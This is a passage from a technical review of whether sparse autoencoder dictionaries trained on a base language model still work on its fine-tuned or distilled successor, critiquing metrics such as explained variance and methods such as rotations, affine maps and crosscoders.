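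Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift, rather than creating new ones. They support this with a case study of one behaviour, in which base-dictionary features that became active after fine-tuning affected the chat model's output.

The two ratios are weaker evidence for drift than they appear. Suppose both activation vectors have length 1 and the dictionary leaves a squared error of 0.2, which is not unusual. If the cosine similarity between the models is 0.8, the squared distance between them is $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the explained ratio is 0.5. A dictionary could reach that value by reconstructing everything the two models share and missing half of the difference, so a ratio of 0.5 is compatible with a large chat-specific component that the dictionary can't represent.

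The intersection ratio has no baseline. With TopK, even a meaningless change in the activation will replace some features near the cutoff. Adding a random vector of the right length to the base model's activations would show how much of the turnover comes from such changes, but Galichin and colleagues don't report this control. The similarity between the two models' activations also explains much of the dictionary's transfer. In their token selection, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more on at least 83% of tokens, so a dictionary that reconstructs one model's activations well should do reasonably well on the other's.

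### Transfer at different depths

Even the deepest layers in that study were some way from the end of the model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, tested deeper layers, but in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features in the same way on the base and instruction-tuned versions, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, and inserted both into the tuned model.

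From layer 1 to layer 23, the two dictionaries had nearly identical effects on the model's loss. At layer 27, the deepest layer tested, the base dictionary did clearly worse. The pattern was the same on responses that the tuned model generated, where the base dictionary at layer 27 raised the loss much more than the tuned model's own dictionary did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the deepest representations are the most sensitive to instruction tuning.

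They also found nearly identical explained variance up to layer 23, but this result deserves less weight. Their formula divides the error by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance, so a dictionary gets credit for reproducing the average vector. If the average vector's squared length is three times the variance, dictionaries that score 0.70 and 0.60 under the standard formula score 0.925 and 0.90 under theirs. This shrinks a gap of ten points to 2.5, a problem that doesn't affect the loss results.

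It is unclear whether ordinary language models behave the same way near the output. If they do, a dictionary that transfers well at a middle layer may not transfer well at the end of the model, where it would be most useful for explaining which token the model predicts next.

### How many features does fine-tuning change?

If fine-tuning mostly changes how active existing features are, researchers can use one dictionary to count the changes. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They applied the same dictionary, which has 28,672 features, to the model's layer 25 activations before and after fine-tuning. Because they started from a chat model, this tests transfer across a small further step, not from a base model.

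The 100 features that changed most, about 0.35% of the dictionary, accounted for 25% of the total change. The change was therefore strongly concentrated, although most of it was spread over the other features. When Zhang and colleagues set the most-changed features to zero, accuracy on a mathematics test dropped rapidly, while removing randomly chosen features did little harm. This comparison favours the changed features, because a feature has to be active to change much, and most randomly chosen features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given text. Features with the same average activity that hardly changed would have been a fairer control.

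Many of the changes can also be predicted without any fine-tuning. With worked solutions from LIMO in the original model's prompt, 57 of the 100 most-shifted features were the same as after fine-tuning. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one on average. Similar experiments with programming and health data gave overlaps of 62 and 57. Since a prompt can't create new features, this supports the idea that fine-tuning on a small dataset uses features the model already has.

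But a count of changed features covers only what the dictionary can represent. The total change in an activation is

$$x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}} = (\hat{x}_{\text{after}} - \hat{x}_{\text{before}}) + (e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}})$$

where $e$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The 25% is a share of the change in the features, which determine only the first bracket. If fine-tuning created a direction that the dictionary lacks, most of it would end up in the second. Reporting the size of both brackets would show how much of the change the dictionary had captured.

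Zhang and colleagues also assume, citing the Gemma Scope work, that a feature usually still represents similar concepts after fine-tuning. The transfer tests on Gemma measured loss and reconstruction, which don't show whether a feature has kept its meaning. A direction can still help reconstruct activations even if the fine-tuned model uses it for something else.

### Better reconstruction, worse detection

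Researchers who borrow a dictionary usually want to do something with its features, and the score that matters to them is how well that works. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from October 2026, compared dictionaries on a practical task, telling AI-generated text from human writing. They built three detectors, each a simple linear classifier on the features of four layers of Gemma-2-2B:

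- The first used the base model and the published Gemma Scope dictionaries.
- The second also used the base model, but with Gemma Scope dictionaries that they had trained further on texts from the detection task.
- For the third, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B itself to detect AI text, and then adapted the dictionaries to the activations of this new model.

The adapted dictionaries reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations much better than the base model's. On COLING, the main dataset, explained variance was between 0.95 and 0.97 for the fine-tuned model and between 0.85 and 0.89 for the base model. The fine-tuned model also needed fewer active features. At the deepest of the four layers, its L0 was 7, compared with 74 for the base model.

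The next table shows how well the detectors worked. The score is the probability, in percent, that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one, so guessing gives 50. The last column gives the scores for the fine-tuned model used directly, without a dictionary.

| Test texts | Base model, published dictionaries | Base model, adapted dictionaries | Fine-tuned model, adapted dictionaries | Fine-tuned model alone |
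|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING, like the training texts | 97.1 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| COLING, first set of new texts | 96.2 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| COLING, second set of new texts | 94.2 | 95.9 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| RAID, a separate benchmark | 95.2 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 93.6 |

The detector using the fine-tuned model's dictionaries was the best of the three on texts like those in training, but the detectors using the base model's dictionaries were better on all three sets of new texts. The difference was largest on the second COLING set. With the threshold set so that 5% of human texts were wrongly flagged, the fine-tuned model's detector caught 48% of the AI texts in that set, compared with 82% for the published base dictionaries and 89% for the adapted ones.

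Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction scores don't always match usefulness. The result is real, but the dictionaries probably didn't cause the detector's worse performance. The fine-tuned model did poorly on new texts even without a dictionary, and the detector built from its features always scored within about 2.5 points of it. The dictionaries seem to have accurately described a model that had learned cues specific to its training data.

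High explained variance may be a by-product of the same specialisation. A model trained only to separate two classes needs little other information, so its activations may vary mainly along a few directions, which a dictionary can reconstruct with a few features. The drop in L0 towards the deeper layers fits this explanation, though Dugan and colleagues didn't test it. The base model needs information to predict any next token, so its activations are harder to reconstruct and contain more that could be useful on unfamiliar text.

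The base model's features can do well on new texts without being genuine detectors of AI writing. In the COLING detector with the published dictionaries, some of the strongest features were for HTML attributes and software licences, which indicate where a text came from more than who wrote it.

Explained variance therefore can't be used to choose between dictionaries for two different models, because it depends on how simple each model's activations are. It is more informative when the model and the text stay fixed, as in the comparison with a ceiling. Even then it can mislead, since Qwen's chat model predicted text better with the dictionary that explained 17 points less of the variance. Researchers have to test candidate dictionaries on the task they will be used for, and on texts from new sources. On familiar texts, detection accuracy and explained variance were both higher for the fine-tuned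 model, but it was the worse choice on all other texts.

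## Why a dictionary can fail on a distilled successor

A base model's dictionary may reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations badly because they are longer than the base model's, point in other directions, or contain something the dictionary has no feature for. Explained variance alone is not enough to identify the cause, which matters because some of these problems can be fixed with a single multiplication and others require new training.

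### What a given change in the activations should cost

A simple calculation gives a benchmark. Suppose a dictionary is perfect on the base model but ignores fine-tuning altogether. Given the fine-tuned model's activation $x_f$ for some token, it returns the base model's activation $x_b$ for the same token. Both sets of activations are centred, meaning that their average is zero. Every $x_b$ has length 1, every $x_f$ has length $s$, and the cosine similarity between them is $c$. The squared error is

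$$\lVert x_f - x_b \rVert^2 = s^2 + 1 - 2sc$$

and the variance of the fine-tuned activations is $s^2$, so

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{s^2 + 1 - 2sc}{s^2} = \frac{2c}{s} - \frac{1}{s^2}$$

If only the directions change, $s = 1$ and the result is $2c - 1$. A cosine of 0.96 gives 0.92, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0. If only the lengths change, $c = 1$ and the result is

$$1 - \left(\frac{s-1}{s}\right)^2$$

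Doubling the length gives 0.75, but halving it gives 0, because the same error then counts against a much smaller variance.

A real dictionary can score lower than this formula predicts, because it makes errors on the base model too. It can also score higher, because its encoder receives $x_f$ and can follow part of the change. For instance, a longer vector usually produces larger feature activations. But a score far below the formula's value means that the dictionary is doing something worse than ignoring the fine-tuning.

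The course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* provides two cases to compare with the formula. It applied published dictionaries for Mistral-7B and the first-generation Gemma 2B (not Gemma-2-2B) to a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma model fine-tuned on Python code, respectively. The text came from each dictionary's own training data, so unfamiliar text wasn't a factor. In the table, silent features are those that were never active on a sample of 256,000 tokens.

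| Model | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss | Silent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 83 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 90 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| Gemma base | 54 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 48.1% |
| Gemma, Python | 85 | −10.27 | 4.21 | 0.1% |

For Mistral, the average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations was 0.965, so the formula gives 0.93, an error of 7%. The dictionary already missed 32% of the variance on the base model. If the two errors are unrelated, they add up to 39%, which leaves an explained variance of 0.61. The measured value was 0.58, so a small change in direction could account for most of the drop from the base model's 0.68.

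For Gemma, the cosine was 0.669, for which the formula gives 0.34, far from the actual score of −10.27. Changed directions alone can't produce such a score, since even a reconstruction of the right length pointing in exactly the opposite direction would score −3. At a cosine of 0.669, the formula reaches −10.27 only if the reconstructions are nearly four times as long as the activations. The dictionary's output was evidently far too large. The number of active features rose by more than half, and nearly all the silent features became active, though only weakly. The highest activation in a sample of 100 of them was 1.1. A changed scale, a shifted average or badly fitting thresholds could each have contributed.

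The Python model was also two steps away from the base model, because its developer had started from Gemma's chat version, and the dictionary already fails on that chat version. The 2024 team whose transfer tests succeeded on Mistral and Qwen found that the weights of Gemma 2B's base and chat versions were unusually different, and attributed the failure to this. That difference explains why transfer is hard for this pair, but not what went wrong in the activations. Later Gemma models don't share the problem. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies base dictionaries directly to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, relying on Google DeepMind's successful transfer test.

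### Length, average and outliers

A change of scale is the easiest problem to find. The activations differ in average length between the two models, and the reconstructions point in roughly the right direction but have the wrong length. A researcher can fix this by dividing the fine-tuned model's activations by the ratio of the average lengths, running the dictionary, and multiplying the reconstructions by the same ratio.

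The formula also shows that changing a reconstruction's length can raise its explained variance to at most $c^2$, where $c$ is its cosine similarity to the activation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.72 and an explained variance of 0.50 for a Qwen3-1.7B base dictionary on the instruction-tuned model. Since $0.72^2$ is about 0.52, the lengths were already close to the best possible, and the remaining error was in the directions.

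An error in the same study shows why it is worth checking the set-up before looking for causes in the model. In an earlier test, the researchers read the activations after block 23 of the network, although the dictionary had been trained on activations after block 27. The explained variance was 0.82, much higher than at the correct layer.

Fine-tuning can also shift the average activation. Suppose it adds the same vector $m$ to every activation, perhaps because the model now always answers as an assistant. The variance doesn't change, but a dictionary that leaves out $m$ makes an extra squared error of $\lVert m \rVert^2$ on every token. The shift also adds a constant to each feature's input, which may make some features active on almost every token and others never active. Subtracting the difference between the two models' average activations before encoding and adding it back after decoding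 corrects for the shift.

A large average shared by both models can also make them look more similar than they are, because cosine similarity usually compares the raw vectors. Suppose the average has a squared length of 3 and the variance around it is 1, so the raw vectors have a squared length of about 4. A raw cosine of 0.96 then gives a squared distance of $2 \times 4 \times 0.04 = 0.32$. That is 32% of the variance, so the benchmark is 0.68 instead of 0.92. After centring, the cosine is only 0.84.

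Outliers, the few tokens with extremely long activation vectors, can ruin the score even when everything else transfers. The 2024 team listed the tokens responsible:

- In Mistral's base model, 0.19% of tokens were outliers. Of these, 63% were the marker that begins a text, 26% were first newlines and 11% were paragraph symbols.
- In Mistral's chat model, 0.22% were outliers, with 53% of them beginning-of-text markers and 46% newlines.
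- In Qwen's base model, 0.05% were outliers, and all were beginning-of-text markers.
- In Qwen's chat model, 0.17% were outliers. Only 29% were beginning-of-text markers, and the rest were other tokens among the first ten of a passage.

In Qwen, fine-tuning changed which tokens received long vectors. The base model's dictionary was trained on long vectors only at the beginning-of-text marker, and it failed to reconstruct the new ones. Its explained variance on the chat model was −160% with the long vectors included and 59% without them.

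The sign of this problem is a score that recovers when the researcher drops fewer than 1% of tokens. Dropping them is also the usual repair, but it is risky for a distilled reasoning model. If the markers around the model's reasoning or the newlines between its steps have long vectors, the researcher will exclude the tokens where one stage of reasoning ends and another begins. The researcher can keep those tokens in the analysis by briefly training the dictionary further on the new activations, as the 2024 team did.

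### Rotated directions

Two models can also represent the same properties along different directions. In the simplest case, every activation of the second model is a rotated copy of the first model's activation. For example, a dictionary trained on the first model might have two features, along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose activations cannot be negative. It rebuilds the activation $(2, 0)$ with its first feature. A quarter turn changes this activation to $(0, 2)$. The dictionary still rebuilds it perfectly, but with the second feature, so the features' names are now wrong. A half turn changes the original activation to $(-2, 0)$, and neither feature can rebuild any of it.

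In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took nine copies of Pythia-70M that EleutherAI had trained independently from different random seeds, trained dictionaries on one copy, and applied them to the others. The average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the place in the network, and was negative throughout the later layers.

McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of copies. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the centred activations of two copies on the same tokens, one token per row. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix $R$ that minimises

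$$\lVert A_2 R - A_1 \rVert^2$$

among all matrices that preserve lengths and angles. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition $A_2^\top A_1 = U \Sigma V^\top$, which gives $R = UV^\top$. With the activations rotated by $R$, the same dictionaries explained 85% to 99% of the variance, without any retraining.

The rotations were large. For an $n$-dimensional space, the average cosine similarity between an axis and its rotated version is

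$$1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert^2}{2n}$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing. McCann's measurements give about 0.0006 across seeds, so the axes of one copy had essentially no relation to those of another.

Rotation also occurred within a single training run. A dictionary trained on one copy after 3,000 steps had an explained variance of 0.91 at that point. On the same copy after 143,000 steps, its explained variance was −0.86, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. The average cosine between the old and new axes was about 0.72. McCann tested only one layer of one copy in this way.

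The high scores after rotation are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. McCann ran a similar experiment on a tiny model trained to match brackets, where rotation raised explained variance to between 0.976 and 0.990. But random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A dictionary can therefore score well on vectors that share only these statistics with the activations. In the Pythia models, the activations of single features also matched poorly, with an average correlation across tokens below 0.08 before rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

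When McCann trained a separate dictionary on each copy, the feature directions matched across copies at an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. This is also hard to reconcile with random rotations. If one copy's activations are a random rotation of another's, its feature directions should be rotated too, and among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest match to any given direction has a cosine similarity below 0.2. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but this doesn't explain why a decoder trained on rotated activations would keep unrotated directions. The dictionaries may have started from the same random directions and moved little, which would make their decoders agree whatever the models had learned.

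These results matter most for students trained from fresh weights, which have their own coordinates. A dictionary trained on another model will probably fail on such a student even if both models represent the same properties. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, however, inherited Llama-3.1-8B's coordinates. Pythia's change during training isn't closely comparable to this case, since step 3,000 was only 2% of the way through pretraining. For a successor like DeepSeek's, a rotation fitted between the two models should barely move the axes and improve the reconstruction very little. A large improvement would be evidence of an unexpectedly large change.

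### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

A rotation can't connect models with different numbers of dimensions, and it can't correct a changed scale or a shifted average. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a more flexible map that does all of this. They fitted two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift. With $x_b$ for the model that has a dictionary and $x_s$ for the one that needs it, the maps are

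$$x_b \approx P x_s + p \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_s \approx Q x_b + q$$

Training reduces the squared error of each map, and also penalises the pair if going to the other model and back doesn't return the original vector. To use the old dictionary, one could convert each activation with the first map, run the dictionary, and convert the result back with the second. Because every step is affine, the whole procedure is equivalent to a new dictionary for the second model:

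$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}} P, \qquad b_{\text{enc}}' = b_{\text{enc}} + W_{\text{enc}}\, p$$

$$d_i' = Q d_i, \qquad b_{\text{dec}}' = Q\, b_{\text{dec}} + q$$

Feature 5,000 keeps its number but gets a new direction and a new encoder row.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on models of different sizes from the same family. Dictionaries moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained, much more than dictionaries trained on the larger model would. This is partly because the smaller model has fewer dimensions, so the transferred directions all lie in a limited part of the larger space. The map itself also loses information. When they started a computation in the 2B model and finished it in the 9B model, the next-token loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models on their own.

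A transferred dictionary was more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training that started from a converted Pythia-70M dictionary reached an explained variance of about 0.9 with 30% to 50% less computation, including the computation used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering directions that make a model answer in a particular language. The directions for some languages worked almost as well as the larger model's own, while the others hardly worked.

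None of these pairs was a base model and its own distilled successor, but the method should be easier to apply to such a pair if both models have the same number of dimensions. However, it can hide what distillation changed. If distillation doubled the strength of a reflection direction, an affine map trained to make the two models' activations agree would halve it, and the reflection feature would seem unchanged. A rotation is safer because it can't stretch any direction, but it can still hide a change in which directions the model uses. To compare two models, a researcher should therefore use the least flexible map that makes the dictionary work, and fit it on ordinary text instead of the reasoning traces under study.

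### Thresholds that no longer fit

Even a small change in the activations can alter which features are active. Suppose two features of a JumpReLU dictionary both have a threshold of 1, and their values before thresholding are 1.05 and 0.95, so only the first is active. If fine-tuning changes the values to 0.95 and 1.05, only the second is active. The cosine similarity between the two pairs of values is 0.995, but the similarity between the resulting feature activations is 0.

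Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a gap of this kind in Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version separately on four tasks and compared it before and after, using a published dictionary of 262,144 features for that version. The table gives average cosine similarities after training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

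| Layer | Activation vectors | Feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

At layer 22, the similarity of the feature activations fell to about 0.71 after fine-tuning on mathematics or on refusing harmful requests, and to 0.87 after fine-tuning on only 50 examples of tool use.

Chopra sees this as evidence that the fine-tuned model's features diverge substantially while its activations barely move. Thresholds probably account for some of the gap, but the comparison doesn't show how much. The activation vectors weren't centred, so a large shared average may have inflated the first column. In a dictionary this wide, several features may also have nearly the same direction. If one turns off and a close neighbour turns on, the feature activations change a lot while the reconstruction and its meaning barely change. Comparing feature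 values before thresholding would separate the thresholds' effect from a real change in direction.

A change in L0 is the usual sign that thresholds no longer fit. TopK dictionaries have a fixed L0, so the same problem can appear instead as a large turnover among the weakest active features. A researcher can repair a JumpReLU dictionary by multiplying all its thresholds by one number, chosen so that L0 on ordinary text matches the base model's. Adjusting each threshold separately would restore every feature's old frequency and remove evidence that the successor uses some features more than the base model did.

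### New directions and unfamiliar text

If fine-tuning creates a direction that the dictionary lacks, none of these adjustments will recover it. Explained variance may still drop only slightly if the new direction carries little of the variance. Error that remains after the best affine map and lies mostly along a few directions suggests that this has happened. Training additional features on the successor's activations is the way to repair it.

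In Chopra's experiments, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change at layer 7, depending on the task, and for 17% to 33% at layer 22. Fine-tuning might have created that direction or strengthened one that the model already used, so a concentrated change isn't necessarily a new direction. A few outlier tokens could also dominate the calculation at layer 7.

A dictionary can fail because of the text rather than a change in the model. If so, the base model's score also falls on the same text. The fall can be small. For a set of Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries, *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports an average explained variance of 77.6% on text like that used in training and 75.9% on Wikipedia articles. But this was a mild test, because most of the training text came from the Pile, which includes Wikipedia.

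Reasoning traces could be harder for a dictionary to reconstruct because of their length as well as their content. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes about 12,400 tokens on an average competition problem, while researchers often train dictionaries on passages of about a thousand tokens. Those passages contain no examples of how the model represents a token that follows ten thousand others. Plotting explained variance against position in the trace would reveal this problem. If explained variance starts high and declines steadily, the remedy is to train on complete traces. If it is low from the first sentence, length isn't the main cause.

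### Dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B

Several groups have avoided these problems by training dictionaries on the distilled model itself. These dictionaries include the layer 19 dictionary that Galichin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues studied, and a set named Llama Scope R1 from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of dictionaries, dates the release of Llama Scope R1 to February 2025 on its page *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*.

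OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains three versions, each trained on 800 million tokens. The first used only SlimPajama (general text), the second only OpenR1-Math (mathematical reasoning), and the third equal amounts of both. Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K* gives the settings of one mixed version, a JumpReLU dictionary with 32,768 features for the residual stream after layer 23. It was trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, so even a dictionary made for this model may be unreliable in the later parts of a long trace.

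Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* contains two dictionaries for the teacher, R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on OpenR1-Math. They can't be used directly on the student because R1 is a much larger model with a different residual stream.

Nobody appears to have published the explained variance of a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Successful transfers to chat models make a reasonable score plausible, at least in the middle layers and on ordinary text. But distillation on long reasoning traces may change a model more than chat training does, and the traces are unlike most of the text the base dictionaries were trained on.

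The public dictionaries would make the measurement fairly easy. Fudan researchers also trained the Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries, which include a set with about as many features as Llama Scope R1. One could score a base dictionary and OpenMOSS's SlimPajama-only dictionary for the same layer on the distilled model's activations. On general text, the gap between their scores would mainly reflect the change of model, if the dictionaries have similar sparsity and training. Comparing this with the gap on reasoning traces would show whether the change matters more for reasoning. The dictionary trained only on OpenR1-Math would then show how much of the remaining error comes from unfamiliar text.

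A base dictionary's score on the distilled model should be compared with the scores of the distilled model's own dictionaries. The dictionary from Galichin and colleagues explains only 68.5% of the variance, so a base dictionary that explained 60% would be close to it, although a fair comparison would require the same layer, text and sparsity.

If the gap is large, adapting the base dictionary would probably take less compute than training a new one. *Resa* (2025), which extracts reasoning abilities from one model and trains them into another, tries both continuing to train an existing dictionary on the reasoning model's activations and training a new one from random weights.

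### Single features in a dictionary that fails

Explained variance adds up the errors from the whole activation vector, whereas a single feature reads only one direction of it. Let $w_i$ be feature $i$'s row of the encoder and $b_i$ its offset, and let $\Delta = x_f - x_b$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to an activation. Before the threshold, the feature's value in the fine-tuned model is

$$w_i \cdot x_f + b_i = (w_i \cdot x_b + b_i) + w_i \cdot \Delta$$

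If $\Delta$ is perpendicular to $w_i$, feature $i$'s pre-activation doesn't change, however large $\Delta$ is. For example, suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same vector, whose squared length is nine times the variance. A dictionary that reconstructs everything except the shift has an explained variance of −8, but every feature whose encoder row is perpendicular to the shift is active on exactly the same tokens as before. This can fail with TopK, because other features may displace such a feature from the top $k$.

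To look for such surviving features, the Gemma 2B researchers took 1,000 features and correlated each one's activations in the base model with its activations in the Python model. The average was 0.39, compared with 0.96 for Mistral, but about 10% of the Gemma features had a correlation above 0.8. Correlation ignores changes of scale, so it can stay high for a feature whose activations are all four times too large.

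The researchers warn that the surviving 10% could be noise. One reason to suspect this is that they removed outlier tokens when they calculated explained variance and loss, but not when they compared features. The first token of a passage is often an outlier, and it had nearly the same activation in both models. A feature that responds strongly to that token could therefore have a high correlation even if its activations on all other tokens were unrelated. Repeating the comparison without outliers would test this. The researchers also didn't read the passages that activated these features in the Python model, so they couldn't say whether the old names still fitted.

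The features' effects on the output had an average similarity of 0.95 across the two models, but they would have been similar whether or not the fine-tuned model still used the features. Both effects came from multiplying the same dictionary direction by an output matrix that fine-tuning had hardly changed. The researchers first took the similarity as further support, then pointed out this problem in a later correction.

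Intervening in the fine-tuned model gives better evidence. The Qwen3-1.7B dictionary in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* explained only half of the variance, but intervening on the features the researchers had chosen flipped the result in all 30 test cases. The researchers treat this as the decisive check on those features, ahead of reconstruction quality. The result supports the claim that these directions affect the instruction-tuned model, but it does not test the rest of the dictionary.

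A large effect isn't enough by itself, though. When McCann took steering directions from one Pythia copy and added them to another without rotating them, the directions changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as they had in the original copy. A direction that has no particular meaning in a model can still disrupt it. The effect has to be the one we'd expect from the feature's name, and larger than that of a random direction of the same length.

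Failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that a property is missing from a distilled model, because the model may still represent it along a direction the encoder no longer reads correctly. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the feature names still apply either, as the quarter turn in two dimensions shows. To show that feature 5,000 still means "reflection" in the successor, a researcher would have to compare its activations in both models on the same tokens, name it again from the successor's own text, and ablate it there.

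## Features said to exist only in the fine-tuned model

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two models at once, rather than trained on one and moved to the other. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for comparing models. It seems well suited to showing whether a fine-tuned model has features that its base model lacks, but the usual L1 penalty can create false differences.

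### Two directions for every feature

For each token, the encoder of a crosscoder receives the activation vectors of both models and computes one list of feature activations. The decoder then rebuilds both vectors from that list, with a separate set of directions for each model:

$$\hat{x}_b = b_b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\,b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{x}_f = b_f + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\,f}$$

The letter $b$ marks the base model and $f$ the fine-tuned one. Feature 5,000 has the same activation $z_i$ for both models but two directions. If only the fine-tuned model represents the property, a base direction would just add error, so training should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

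$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\,f} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\,b} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^{\,f} \rVert,\ \lVert d_i^{\,b} \rVert)}\right)$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 if its base direction has length zero. A feature counts as "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Features that score 0.1 or less are "base-only", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared.

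A property that the base model lacks should lead to a short base direction, but a short base direction can also have other causes. Minder and colleagues identify two, and both come from the crosscoder's L1 penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \left(\lVert d_i^{\,b} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\,f} \rVert\right)$$

### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

The first cause is that the penalty can shrink a weak direction to nothing. Suppose both models represent a property along the same direction, with a strength of 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model. If the feature's activation is always 1 when the property is present, the two lengths $\ell_f$ and $\ell_b$ have to account for these strengths. With squared errors and $\lambda = 0.4$, training minimises

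$$(0.6 - \ell_f)^2 + (0.2 - \ell_b)^2 + 0.4\,(\ell_f + \ell_b)$$

The penalty takes 0.2 off each length, which leaves 0.4 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model. These trained lengths give a score of 1, which counts as chat-only, but the correct lengths would have given 0.83, below the limit for a chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues call this reduction to 0 complete shrinkage.

The other cause, called latent decoupling, is that the crosscoder can split a shared property into separate features. Suppose at least one model represents a property on each of 100 tokens, always with strength 1. Both models represent it on 80 of them, only the fine-tuned model on 10, and only the base model on the other 10. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct this perfectly.

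| Features in the dictionary | L1 penalty, divided by $\lambda$ | Feature activations used |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 100 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 90 + 90 = 180 | 180 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries, so it does not favor the first. The second also uses one fewer feature, which leaves room for another. Its chat-only feature is active on 90 tokens, but the base model represents the same property on 80 of them.

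BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It does not penalise the lengths, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. It also limits how many features are active, which favours the first dictionary because that dictionary needs 100 activations instead of 180.

### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues measure how much of each feature is present in the base model's activations, a method they call latent scaling. They take the feature's chat direction $d$ and its activation $z_t$ on each token $t$, and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the base model's activations $x_t$. The quantity to minimise is

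$$\sum_t \lVert \beta\, z_t\, d - x_t \rVert^2$$

and the least-squares solution is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot x_t)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_t z_t^2}$$

They fit a second coefficient to the chat model's activations and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the base model has little activation along this direction when the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means it has as much as the chat model.

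In the shrinkage example, the coefficients are 0.5 for the base model and 1.5 for the fine-tuned model, so the ratio is 0.33, even though the base direction has length zero. In the splitting example, the coefficients are $80/90$ for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned model, so the ratio is 0.89.

The same fit can identify the cause. If the penalty has shrunk the base direction, the missing part is in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model. If the crosscoder has split the property, the missing part is already in the base reconstruction because another feature contributes it. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate one ratio from the errors and another from the reconstructions. They call a chat-only feature truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

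The fit has no constant term, which can make a new feature look shared. Suppose a feature is always active with strength 1 in the chat model and absent from the base model, but both models' average activations also extend one unit along its direction. The coefficients are then 2 for the chat model and 1 for the base model, so their ratio is 0.5 instead of 0. Subtracting each model's average first would avoid this.

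### How many chat-only features failed

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. They then repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. In the table, a feature counts as false if its latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6.

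| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
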